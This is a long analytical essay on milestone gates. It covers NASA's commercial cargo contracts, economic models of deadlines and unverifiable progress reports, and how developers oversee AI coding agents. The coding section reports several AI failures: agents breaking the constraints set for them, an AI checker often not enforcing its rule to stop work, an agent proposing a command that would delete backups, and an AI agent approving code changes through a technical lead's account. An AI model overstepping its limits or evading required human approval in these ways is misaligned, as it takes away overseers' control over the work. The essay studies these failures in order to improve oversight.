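| Company's own contribution | About $454 million | Raised too little to continue | About $590 million |
| Final demonstration planned for | September 2009 | Never flew | December 2010 |
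| Final demonstration flown in | May 2012 | Never flew | September 2013 |

### Late flights and extra milestones

Fixed payments limited what NASA owed but did little to keep the companies on schedule. Both successful companies finished more than two and a half years late. SpaceX feared that NASA would end its agreement, but the programme office decided to continue as long as the company was making technical progress and had a credible plan. The decision was reasonable, since Lindenmoyer put the average delay for a new rocket at 27 months or more. It also shows that a milestone date does little to keep a company on schedule when the principal expects the company to miss it.

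The delays mattered more as NASA's other plans fell through. In 2010 President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, the programme whose vehicles were meant to replace the Shuttle, and the Shuttle made its last flight in July 2011. Commercial cargo had gone from a secondary plan to the main one, and Hackler writes that the cargo companies were now "too important to fail".

Congress added $300 million to the programme for fiscal year 2011. NASA gave SpaceX 18 more milestones and Orbital 10, mainly for tests that would reduce the risk of failure. The new money increased SpaceX's maximum payment by 42% and Orbital's by 69%.

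NASA got additional work for the extra payments, so they weren't ordinary cost overruns. Orbital's additional work included a trial launch of its Antares rocket with a dummy spacecraft. But some of the tests should perhaps have been in the agreements from the start. SpaceX had originally proposed testing its spacecraft in a vacuum and for electromagnetic interference, but it and NASA dropped those tests because the budget was too small. The original price was low partly because NASA had left out work it later decided it needed.

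### A separate limit on dangerous actions

The companies could design their vehicles largely as they liked, but any vehicle coming within 660 feet of the station had to meet hundreds of safety and technical requirements, which NASA checked as closely as it would under an ordinary contract.

During the May 2012 flight, reflections from part of the station caused two of the Dragon capsule's sensors to disagree. SpaceX's controllers ordered the capsule to retreat, used a software change to narrow one sensor's field of view, and tried again. NASA then gave final permission for the astronauts to capture the capsule with the station's robotic arm. Withholding a milestone payment would not have prevented a collision, so NASA needed a limit that applied before each dangerous action and someone able to stop the approach.

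NASA also needed to check launch risk separately. A SpaceX cargo launch failed in June 2015. According to the inspector general's summary in SpaceRef's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure*, the station programme had departed from existing procedures when it evaluated the risks of commercial cargo launches.

### How much cheaper was it?

NASA used a cost model based on its past projects to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost to develop in the agency's traditional way. The estimates ranged from $443 million to about $4 billion. The actual cost was about $400 million, which appears to include some $90 million for the company's smaller Falcon 1.

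The new approach was about 10% cheaper than the lowest estimate and ten times cheaper than the highest, which is the comparison usually repeated. We can't tell from so wide a range how much the payment method saved. SpaceX also differed from a traditional contractor in other ways, such as making many of its own parts and using ordinary commercial components where it could.

The comparison covers only the rocket, not the Dragon capsule, whose heat shield was based on a material that NASA had developed in the 1990s, or the money spent on Rocketplane Kistler. Hackler puts total government funding for Orbital's system at $425 million, $137 million more than NASA paid Orbital for milestones, because other public sources helped pay for the launch site in Virginia.

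Orbital hoped to earn back its own investment from later cargo flights, for which NASA was the main customer. Lindenmoyer noted that prices in the eventual delivery contracts were significantly higher than in the companies' original proposals, partly because of added requirements and better knowledge of costs. NASA may therefore have paid for some of the companies' share of development through higher prices per flight.

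Even without the cost model, there is a good case for the programme. NASA got two working cargo systems for $684 million in milestone payments, and the companies put in more than $1 billion. The expected price per mission was also lower than for the European and Japanese cargo vehicles, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013). The programme office never had more than 14 civil servants, and the GAO praised its low overheads in 2009.

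### Paying for deliveries before the demonstration

In December 2008 NASA signed separate contracts for regular deliveries, worth $1.6 billion for 12 SpaceX flights and $1.9 billion for eight by Orbital. Neither company had yet flown the rocket it would use. Orbital had been in the programme for only ten months, and its designs were still preliminary.

The delivery contracts also had fixed prices and milestones, but the milestones marked steps in building each vehicle and didn't depend on a successful demonstration flight. NASA wanted deliveries to begin soon after the demonstrations, and a rocket takes a long time to build. When the demonstrations slipped, NASA was slow to adjust the payments.

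By the end of September 2012, NASA had paid Orbital $910 million under its two agreements, a year before the company first reached the station. At most $288 million of that was for development. The other $622 million or more was for deliveries by a system that had not yet flown. By May 2013, Orbital had received 70% of the price of each of its first three delivery missions, 50% of the fourth and 40% of the fifth.

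The NASA Office of Inspector General questioned whether NASA had made about $150 million of these payments, for the fourth and fifth missions, too early. It also objected to payments for the sixth mission that depended only on the rocket's trial launch, when NASA could have waited for the full demonstration. NASA agreed to match future payments to revised launch dates, but denied that it had taken too much financial risk. It argued that waiting would have put the station's supplies in greater danger.

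Orbital's demonstration succeeded, but the inspector general's criticism still seems right, at least for the later missions, whose launches were far enough away that NASA could have waited. NASA's total exposure to Orbital was over three times the $288 million maximum under the development agreement.

### Later agreements and the missing second supplier

NASA extended the approach to vehicles for astronauts, first with development agreements and then with fixed-price contracts. In early 2014 it also started the Lunar CATALYST initiative to encourage private cargo landers for the Moon. Lunar landers and commercial space stations are even more likely than cargo rockets to depend on NASA as their main customer. If their developers also need private investment, investors will probably want the same promise of future business that Rocketplane Kistler's investors wanted.

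The terms have varied. In an agreement with the launch company United Launch Alliance, NASA fixed the payments in advance but kept sole discretion over whether to accept each milestone. This protects NASA against a company that meets the wording of a milestone without doing useful work. It also makes the promise of payment less valuable to the company, because NASA could reject work that meets the stated terms. Founders dislike milestones that depend on an investor's satisfaction for the same reason.

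A bigger threat to the method is the lack of another supplier. Suppose a company needs another 100 to finish a vehicle, and going without the vehicle would cost NASA 300. The agreement lets NASA refuse, but if nobody else can do the work, NASA is better off paying any sum up to 300, so the company can demand better terms. If a rival would finish the job for 150, NASA has no reason to pay more than that.

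NASA became dependent in this way when the Shuttle retired and only Russia could take its astronauts to the station. According to the inspector general's summary in SpaceRef's *NASA IG Final Report*, NASA was to pay $1.7 billion to fly 30 people between 2012 and 2017, at prices from $47 million to more than $70 million a seat. NASA had little power to refuse the increase, but this doesn't prove that Russia exploited its position, since its costs may have risen too.

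NASA was able to end Rocketplane Kistler's agreement in 2007 with little disruption because SpaceX was still in the programme, the Shuttle was still flying and other companies were ready to compete. By 2013 NASA had two American cargo suppliers, but only SpaceX could bring equipment and experiments back to Earth. Orbital's spacecraft burned up on re-entry, so NASA had no backup for returning cargo.

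## When only the agent can see progress: what contract theory recommends

Before NASA paid for a milestone, its engineers could read the designs and watch the tests. Many principals can't check progress this way. A manager who doesn't read code may not know whether a program works until it is finished, and until then must rely on the developers' reports. Those reports are often unreliable. In a 2006 survey of software practitioners, 86% had encountered false reports, most often about estimates or project status.

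Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite that survey and ask whether a principal can use reports it can't verify. They find that it can, and that under the best contract a bad report doesn't automatically end the project.

### One breakthrough and one deadline

Green and Taylor start with a project that needs a single breakthrough. While the agent works, the breakthrough arrives at random at rate λ, so it takes 1/λ years on average. The work costs the principal c a year. The agent can secretly divert this money, which halts progress and gives the agent a private benefit of φ a year, where φ is at most c. The principal sees only whether the project is finished, and a finished project is worth Π.

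Both sides know that the project will eventually succeed if the agent keeps working, so a principal who could watch the agent would never stop it. In Bergemann and Hege's model of venture capital, by contrast, each failure made the project look worse. Here a deadline serves only to limit diversion. The best one is

T = (1/λ) × ln[(λΠ − c)/φ],

and an agent who finishes at time t before the deadline receives φ(1/λ + T − t).

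Suppose the breakthrough takes a year on average, the work costs $1 million a year, the finished project is worth $10 million, and the agent values diverted money at 50 cents on the dollar. The deadline is then ln(18), or about 2.9 years. The reward starts at $1.95 million and falls to $0.5 million at the deadline. It has to be larger early on because an agent who finishes early gives up more time to divert money.

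An honest agent has a 1 in 18 chance of missing the deadline. A later deadline would let more projects finish, but each extra year would add $0.5 million to the agent's expected pay.

### Why the same deadline fails with two breakthroughs

Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs, each taking a year on average, and only the agent knows when the first one has happened. The other figures stay the same.

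With one month left, an agent who still needs both breakthroughs has about a 0.3% chance of finishing. Diverting that month's money is worth about $42,000 to the agent. The reward for finishing would have to be almost $13 million to make working equally attractive, which is more than the project is worth. A larger reward only delays the diversion, because halving the remaining time halves the value of diverting but cuts the chance of two breakthroughs to about a quarter of what it was. So at some point before any fixed deadline, an agent without the first breakthrough gives up and diverts the money.

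If the principal could see the first breakthrough, it could set a deadline for that breakthrough before the final deadline. Since it can't, it has to ask the agent whether the breakthrough has happened. But if it fires every agent who says "no", agents without a breakthrough will say "yes" and divert money until the final deadline.

The principal could pay agents to report honestly. Suppose agents without a breakthrough would give up a year before the deadline, and the principal asks them at that point whether they have had one. Lying would gain them $500,000 in diverted money, so a severance payment of $500,000 makes them willing to tell the truth. The principal saves the $1 million it would have spent that year, so even a report that nobody can verify is useful. However, this arrangement still ends a project that would have been worth continuing.

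### A soft deadline, then probation

Green and Taylor's solution replaces certain dismissal with a risk of dismissal. In the example, the principal guarantees funding for about 35 months and requires no reports during that time. An agent who finishes within those months receives a reward that depends only on the completion date. The guaranteed funding ends at a soft deadline, when the principal asks whether the first breakthrough has happened.

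An agent who reports a breakthrough at the first deadline gets about 16 more months to finish, and this second deadline is hard. An agent who reports no breakthrough goes on probation. The principal keeps paying for the work but cancels the project at random, at a constant rate of about 6% a month. If the agent reports a breakthrough during probation, the risk of random cancellation ends and the agent gets the same 16 months, however long the probation has lasted.

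The length of the hard deadline, D, satisfies

(λD + 2)e^(−λD) = (λΠ − 2c)/(λΠ − c),

and the cancellation rate is 1/D. So if no breakthrough comes, probation also lasts 16 months on average.

An agent without a breakthrough has no reason to lie. A false "yes" gives the agent 16 months of diverted money, worth about $660,000. An honest "no" followed by work is worth the same on average, because the breakthrough comes before cancellation 57% of the time and is worth about $1.16 million to the agent (0.57 × $1.16 million ≈ $660,000).

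An agent who already has the first breakthrough is better off disclosing it. That agent has a 73% chance of finishing within the 16 months, whereas hiding it would mean a 6% risk of cancellation every month.

The cancellations have to be random because if probation ended on a known date, agents would falsely claim a breakthrough just before it. The principal can secretly pick a random end date when probation begins instead of drawing lots every day.

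This contract is hard to carry out because the principal has to cancel good projects, and the principals in earlier sections couldn't bring themselves to stop even bad ones. In the example, a project on probation is still worth about $2.5 million to the principal after the agent's expected pay. The principal would therefore rather continue when the draw comes up "stop", but an agent who expected it to continue would have no reason to work or to answer honestly.

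Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly sets random deadlines, but they note that US research funders are often vague about what happens when a progress report is late. They see this vagueness as similar to a soft deadline. The similarity is limited, because a vague threat works only if the funder sometimes carries it out.

### Designing the reports and the phases

Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains by making progress reports slightly burdensome for the agent. Suppose a formal report takes effort the agent would pay $50,000 to avoid. A false "yes" is then less attractive, so the principal can allow about five more weeks after a "yes" without encouraging lies.

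This works even if a false report takes no more effort than a true one, because every agent who lies at the soft deadline has to write the report, while an honest agent who finishes earlier never does. The principal must compensate honest agents for the reports they may need to write, so a report that takes a lot of effort does more harm than good. Requiring formal reports from the start also makes the principal worse off, because the reports have no use before the soft deadline.

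The principal also does better if the first phase is somewhat harder than the second. In the example, it would prefer phases that average perhaps 14 and 10 months rather than 12 months each. The contract already gives the agent more time for the first phase, and a harder first phase makes use of that time. But if almost all the work is in one phase, the advantage of having two disappears. A single phase averaging two years would be worth $4.92 million to the principal, compared with $5.24 million for two equal phases.

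Green and Taylor prove that the principal does better when the agent can see the first breakthrough and reports it than when neither side can see it. If neither could, for instance because someone else held the test results, a single deadline would work again, because an agent who might already have made the breakthrough wouldn't give up as the deadline approached. In the example, the gain from an informed agent is tiny. The best contract is worth $5.24 million if the agent can see the breakthrough and $5.22 million if neither side can. Without any diversion, the project would be worth $8 million.

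These results rely on the principal keeping its promises, including the promise to cancel at random. They also assume that the agent has no money to pay a fine, that neither side minds risk, and that everyone knows the project can succeed. If a lack of progress also suggested that the project was bad, the principal would have another reason to stop, which this contract does not account for.

### When splitting a project slows it down

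Green and Taylor conclude that splitting a one-phase project in two is always better, but in their comparison the split adds no work. *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces* (Kim, 2025) considers splits that may add work. The principal can have the agent attempt the whole project directly, which takes one difficult breakthrough, or split it into two easier subprojects. Both sides can see when the first subproject is complete, and a court can verify it, unlike the first breakthrough in Green and Taylor's model.

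In Kim's numerical example, direct breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 1 a year and subproject breakthroughs at a rate of 2, the work costs 1 a year, and the finished project returns 3. Direct work takes a year on average, so its expected surplus is 3 − 1 = 2. The two subprojects take half a year each on average, so their expected surplus is 3 − (½ + ½) = 2. A principal who could trust the agent would therefore have no reason to prefer direct work or subprojects.

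When the agent can divert money, the principal again needs a deadline. Splitting the project lets the principal reward verified progress with more time. In the best contract, completing the first subproject extends the deadline by the average length of a subproject, here half a year.

Direct work, however, has an advantage when time is short. With about five weeks left (0.1 years), the chance of one direct breakthrough is 9.5%, while the chance of completing both subprojects without an extension is 1.8%. With three years left, the chances are 95% and 98%, respectively.

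The better plan depends on what the finished project returns. If the agent values diverted money at half its worth, Kim's formulas give these ranges:

| Return | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Don't start |
| 1.5 to 1.65 | Work directly until the deadline |
| 1.65 to 2.39 | Start with the first subproject, then switch to direct work near the deadline if it isn't done |
| Above 2.39 | Split the project from start to finish |

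A project that returns 3 should therefore be split throughout, even though splitting had no advantage when the principal could trust the agent. A project that returns 2 should switch to direct work about five weeks before the final deadline. A low return justifies only a short deadline, which favours direct work, while a high return makes the chance of completion more important than the cost of a few extra months.

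Splitting may also create extra work, such as preparing an intermediate version that nobody will use. Kim finds that a small slowdown moves the cutoffs but doesn't change the pattern in the table. With the costs used here, the pattern holds as long as the two subprojects together take no more than about 10% longer on average than direct work.

If the subprojects take more than about 26% longer than direct work, direct work is best when returns are low. When returns are high, the principal should switch approaches twice. The agent works directly at first because that is faster. If this hasn't succeeded after a while, the principal asks for the first subproject to check on progress. If the deadline approaches and the subproject still isn't done, the agent goes back to direct work as a last attempt. Kim doesn't give a general rule for slowdowns between 10% and 26%.

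In *Execution vs. Training under Endogenous Deadlines*, Kim and Taylor (2025) study the choice between solving a problem directly and training for it first. They find that the same three factors influence this choice: the milestone, the deadline and the relative speed of the two routes.

The advantage of splitting depends on the checkpoint being verifiable. In the earlier $10 million project with two breakthroughs, Kim's rule for extending the deadline would be worth $5.66 million to the principal if both sides could verify the first breakthrough, compared with $5.24 million under honest reports that nobody can check. So the principal should be willing to pay up to about $420,000 for a reliable test of the first breakthrough. Kim's contract also needs no random cancellation, because the agent can't fake the checkpoint.

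The deadline is necessary only because the agent has no money. Kim shows that if the agent had money, the principal could charge the agent for every month the project remained unfinished and, on completion, pay the agent slightly more than the average total charge. The agent would always work, and the principal would receive almost the full surplus of 2.

### When the first success says something about the project

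In Kim's model, everyone already knows that the project is good, so the checkpoint shows only that the agent has worked. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* (Wolf, 2018) considers a project that may be bad. A first success comes faster, on average, if the project is good, and only a good project can succeed in the second phase. Both sides see the first success, so the agent can't lie about it but can secretly delay it.

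Suppose a first success after two months of work means a 70% chance that the project is good, while one after six months means only a 50% chance. In the second phase, a good project has a 10% chance of success each month, and a month of effort costs the agent $7,000. To cover that cost, the principal must offer a second-phase bonus of $100,000 if the first success took two months and $140,000 if it took six.

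An agent who does nothing for four months and then succeeds after two months of real work gets the $140,000 offer. But the agent knows the chance is really 70% and so expects to earn $9,800 a month for effort worth $7,000.

To prevent this, the principal has to reward an early success more than a late one. In Wolf's best contract, the agent gets a long deadline for the second phase after an early success, and a shorter deadline with a larger share of the reward in immediate cash after a late one. Cash is worth the same whatever the agent privately believes about the project, so it doesn't reward the agent for having misled the principal.

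If another agent can take over, Wolf recommends two deadlines for the first phase. An agent who succeeds before the earlier deadline goes on to do the second phase. An agent who succeeds between the two deadlines gets a payment, but someone else does the second phase, which removes the benefit of delaying. If the agent has not succeeded by the later deadline, the project ends.

Wolf suggests this could help explain why investors replace founders capable of finishing the job. Investors may also prefer a manager with different skills, and the model offers no way to tell these motives apart. As in Green and Taylor's model, the principal must keep its promises and can't make the agent pay.

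An agent with more bargaining power may write the reporting terms itself. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), a startup wants funding to last as long as possible and decides what it will reveal. If the project looks promising from the start, the startup promises only to tell the investor when it is finished. If the project looks weaker, the startup must also promise to disclose a missed milestone by a set date, since otherwise nobody would fund it. An investor with less bargaining power may therefore get the most useful gates on the least promising projects. Senkov assumes that the startup keeps its promises, so false reports don't arise.

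### Setbacks that only the agent can see

In all these models, a breakthrough is permanent. Real projects can also go backwards, for example when engineers discover that a design won't work. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that is finished after a fixed period of work without a setback. Only the agent can see setbacks, and each one erases all progress. The agent can invent a setback to cover up diverted money, or delay reporting a real one and divert money in the meantime.

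Suppose the project needs 12 uninterrupted months and setbacks occur about once a year. Finishing it would take almost 21 months on average. A fixed deadline works badly here because an agent who has a setback with nine months left can't finish in time, and would rather keep quiet and divert the money.

Feng and colleagues give the agent a time budget instead. If a setback leaves at least 12 months in the budget, nothing changes. If it leaves less, the principal either extends the budget to 12 months or cancels the project without paying the agent. The chance of an extension equals the time left divided by the 12 months needed, so it is 75% with nine months left and 25% with three.

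With nine months left, the agent can expect 0.75 × 12 = 9 months, so it loses nothing by reporting the setback immediately. If it hides the setback for two months, it gains two months of diversion but loses two months of expected time afterwards. An agent who finishes receives a fixed fee plus a bonus for the time left in the budget.

In the strictest version, the budget starts at 12 months. In the example, 37% of projects then finish on time, 21% finish late after one or more extensions, and the principal cancels the other 42%. If the work costs $1 million a year and the agent keeps half the value of diverted money, this budget is best for a project worth between about $2.6 million and $3.1 million. A more valuable project justifies a longer budget.

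Feng and colleagues point out that the principal could implement this arrangement as a cost-plus contract with an award fee. The FBI used that type of contract for its Virtual Case File software, which it cancelled in 2005 after spending about $170 million. The agency's director partly blamed the contract. In the model, a project can run far over time and budget and still be cancelled even under the best contract, so that outcome alone doesn't show that the contract was bad. This doesn't vindicate the FBI, though, because the project also had management problems that the model leaves out.

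The principal again has to carry out random cancellations that it would rather avoid. Feng and colleagues examine what happens if nobody can verify that the principal carries them out. If the principal always granted extensions, the agent could report false setbacks and divert money forever, but if the principal never granted them, it would lose projects worth finishing.

As a compromise, the agent sometimes diverts money after receiving an extension, just often enough to make the principal indifferent between extending and canceling. The principal is therefore willing to choose at random. The project is worth less to the principal, yet the principal gives it a longer initial budget, because the extra time makes the agent more likely to finish before the principal needs a threat that it can't make credible.

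### When short contracts are as good as a long one

Long-term promises are no longer needed in a model where both sides can see progress. In *Optimal Project Management*, Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) describe progress as a quantity that drifts towards a target, with random ups and downs. The principal can't tell how much of the movement came from effort and how much from luck. The agent dislikes risk, and can save and borrow privately.

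To encourage effort, the principal has to link pay to progress, which exposes the agent to bad luck, and the agent demands compensation for that risk. In the model, this multiplies the principal's cost of getting effort by 1 + φηrσ², where φ measures how quickly effort becomes burdensome (unlike the φ in Green and Taylor's model), η is the agent's dislike of risk, r is the interest rate and σ measures the randomness of progress. The factor is 5 in one numerical example in the paper.

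The principal therefore asks for less effort than it would if it could observe effort directly. It also abandons the project after a smaller fall in progress and, if it can choose the target, picks a less ambitious one. Effort rises as the project approaches completion because the reward is closer.

Bonatti and colleagues show that a series of short contracts does as well as the best long-term one. Each short contract pays the agent the cost of effort plus a risk premium, adjusted up or down for progress above or below what both sides expected.

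Suppose the effort and the premium come to $18,000 for a month, the expected progress is 10 units, and each unit above or below that is worth $2,000. If the project advances by 7 units, the agent receives $12,000. If it falls back by 2 units, the agent owes the principal $6,000. (In the model, the contracts are continuous rather than monthly.)

At the end of each contract, neither side owes the other anything. The agent has already received the gains and borne the losses, and would do equally well elsewhere. The principal can't do better by changing the next contract. Neither side needs to promise to continue, so the principal can still abandon the project.

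Founders who raise money in rounds risk hold-up, but here the agent receives the reward for past progress before the next negotiation begins.

This result requires that the principal can measure progress continuously and that the agent can pay after a bad month. Many projects don't meet these conditions. A founder with no savings can't agree to such payments, and if only the founder can see progress, the payments would depend on the founder's own reports. The principal must then return to deadlines and to cancellations it would rather avoid.

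Bonatti and colleagues also consider an agent who can secretly speed up the work by taking risks that might destroy the project. While the project is far from completion, the best contract allows this and imposes no penalty if the project collapses. Nearer the end, when there is more to lose, the contract penalises a collapse. The more the agent earns from progress, the larger this penalty must be to discourage rushing. The principal therefore reduces the reward for progress when the penalty begins, and the agent works less hard for a time even though the project is closer to completion.

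## Coding agents: approving plans and approving single actions

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software at a person's request. It can record every file it opens and every command it runs, so the principal, usually a software developer, could check all of its work, unlike the principal in the previous section's contract models, who can't see how the work is going. But nobody has time to read the whole record, so the developer has to choose which decisions to look at closely.

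### One task with four kinds of gate

A coding agent starts with a written request, or prompt. It takes an action, such as changing a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. A prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. By Anthropic's automated classification, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

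Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to replace the shop's old invoicing program. The job takes four hours and 240 actions, 60 of which need permission.

The AI agent spends 15 minutes reading the old program and then writes a plan with three milestones. The developer notices that the plan would convert the stored invoices without keeping the originals, rejects it and asks for one that works on a copy.

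An hour later, the AI agent asks to run a command that deletes temporary files. The command would also delete the folder with the shop's backups, so the developer refuses. If the developer had waited until the next milestone to check the agent's work, the backups would already have been gone.

The first milestone comes after 90 minutes. The new program has to produce the same invoices as the old one for 1,000 past orders, and it gets 40 of them wrong because it rounds sales tax differently. The developer has the AI agent fix the rounding before adding anything else to the program. At the end, the developer reads the finished change, about 3,000 lines of code, and decides whether to add it to the shop's live system.

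| Gate | What the developer judges | Work lost if the answer is no | What the gate can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The approach and its limits | 15 minutes | Later departures from the plan |
| Single action | One command | Almost none | Whether the whole task is on the right track |
| Milestone | Test results for one part | Up to 90 minutes | Damage that nobody can undo |
| Finished change | All the new code | Four hours | Actions that leave no trace in the code |

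OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) recommends a similar approach for updating old business software with Codex, the company's coding agent. Engineers choose one "realistic but bounded" part of the system as a pilot. Codex then describes what the old programs do, designs the replacement, and plans how to test whether the two produce the same results. This gives engineers three documents to check before Codex writes the new program.

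However, a milestone in such a plan isn't always a decision point. Morph's *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* reproduces OpenAI's instructions for writing these plans. The instructions require a plan for any task longer than about an hour, but they tell Codex to continue to the next milestone without asking. A developer who wants to make a decision at each milestone has to arrange that separately.

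### Why people approve almost every action

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading.

That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because most commands are harmless. Suppose two developers each review the same 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous, and each rejects 30. If one developer rejects the dangerous command and the other approves it, both still have an approval rate of 97%.

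Anthropic also ran an experiment that provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

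These figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do any harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

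Anthropic was also studying its own product. It published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review actions badly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found a similar but less dramatic pattern. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services.

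Among developers who carefully review code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving coding agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used the tools.

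Even early in a session, 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so tiredness from answering prompts explains only a small part of the failure. Asking less often would reduce that tiredness, and users already start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission prompts switched off.

The information developers see before deciding may matter more. In the survey, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve, without scrutiny, several of the riskier types of action, such as destructive commands and changes to live systems. These developers may just be more careful. But a command in a permission prompt can also be hard to judge without knowing what it will affect. In the invoicing example, the mistake would be much easier to spot in a list of the files about to be removed than in the command itself.

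### What a rejected plan shows

The 39% rejection rate doesn't by itself show that people review plans well.

Suppose 30 out of 100 plans are flawed. One developer rejects all 30, along with 9 good ones. Another rejects 39 at random, of which about 12 are flawed and 27 are good. Both reject 39% of the plans. To tell the two developers apart, someone would have to follow the plans and see how the work turned out, and Anthropic's figures don't cover that. Developers may also reject a sound plan just to add a detail they left out of the request.

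It can still be sensible to reject many good plans, because each rejection wastes little time. In the invoicing example, approving a fundamentally flawed plan could waste four hours of work, while rejecting a good one wastes perhaps 15 minutes. If a new plan would fix the flaw, the developer should reject any plan with more than about a 6% chance of being fundamentally wrong. Commands are different, because there are dozens to consider and refusing one needlessly may save nothing.

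Plans also suit the way people already work with AI agents, since people make most decisions about what to do and leave the agent most decisions about how to do it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. Many of the developers drew up plans with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately, which they found easier than repairing a large change afterwards.

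But some of these developers treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. One checked the plan but not the steps in between, saying that only the end result mattered. This is risky because agents often break the constraints people set for them. In ANCHOR, a test of whether coding agents follow such constraints, the best system met 70.1% of the requirements, and all the requirements were met in only 19% of tasks.

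*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies what happens when a person has to approve every stage. In its method for Claude Code, the user approves a statement of the decision, a specification, a plan and a task list before any work on the product begins. A separate AI reviewer checks each document for a fixed set of defects. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review found a defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents. This suggests that early drafts often contain defects worth fixing, although the reviewer may have been too strict.

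The work then proceeds in blocks of small tasks, each with a list of files that the AI agent may change. After every block, another AI agent compares the files with the list and is supposed to stop the work if any other file has changed. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of them. Most of the changes came from the researchers' requests during the work or from the computer's environment, so continuing was not always harmful. Still, the AI agent that ran the check also decided whether to apply the rule, and it often didn't, much like managers in companies whose gates seldom stop a project.

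The study covers nine pieces of Abdo and Brom's own work and has no comparison group. It can show where their gates failed, but not whether the work would have gone worse without the gates.

### What experienced users do instead

People change how they supervise a coding agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude Code starts to when it stops.

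Anthropic says experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The Decoder's reading seems to fit the numbers better, because the share of sessions without manual approval doubled while interruptions rose by only four per 100 turns.

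Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic used its own model to classify these reasons.

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give further reason for doubt. Participants rarely watched an AI agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they did notice a problem midway, they couldn't reliably correct it, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and people may supervise longer tasks differently.

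An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes effect at once. A developer who watches the invoicing job can stop it from rewriting the wrong part of the program, but probably can't react in time to save the backups.

Claude Code can also stop on its own initiative. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% offered a choice between approaches and 11% asked for approval or confirmation before an action. These questions let a person decide at points that no one listed in advance. However, the agent has to recognise that it is unsure, so it doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong.

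### More finished work than people can review

If developers approve fewer actions along the way, they have to catch more problems in the finished change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how a software company coped with this. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of finished changes per engineer within a year. Developers submit these changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code.

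He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Part of that increase might have happened without AI, and their more cautious estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one reviewer comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

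These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. On those figures, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose only from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

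The problem was the volume of AI-written code; reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient towards it. Compared with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received slightly more comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the missing reviews had seldom caught anything important, or automated review, which now covered about 84% of pull requests, had replaced them well enough. But counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said their code had become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

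The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller changes. The study was also observational, since developers chose when to start using AI.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that a person gives it. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change. Of the next 263 changes, 71 had only one approval, which an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

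### How far apart the gates should be

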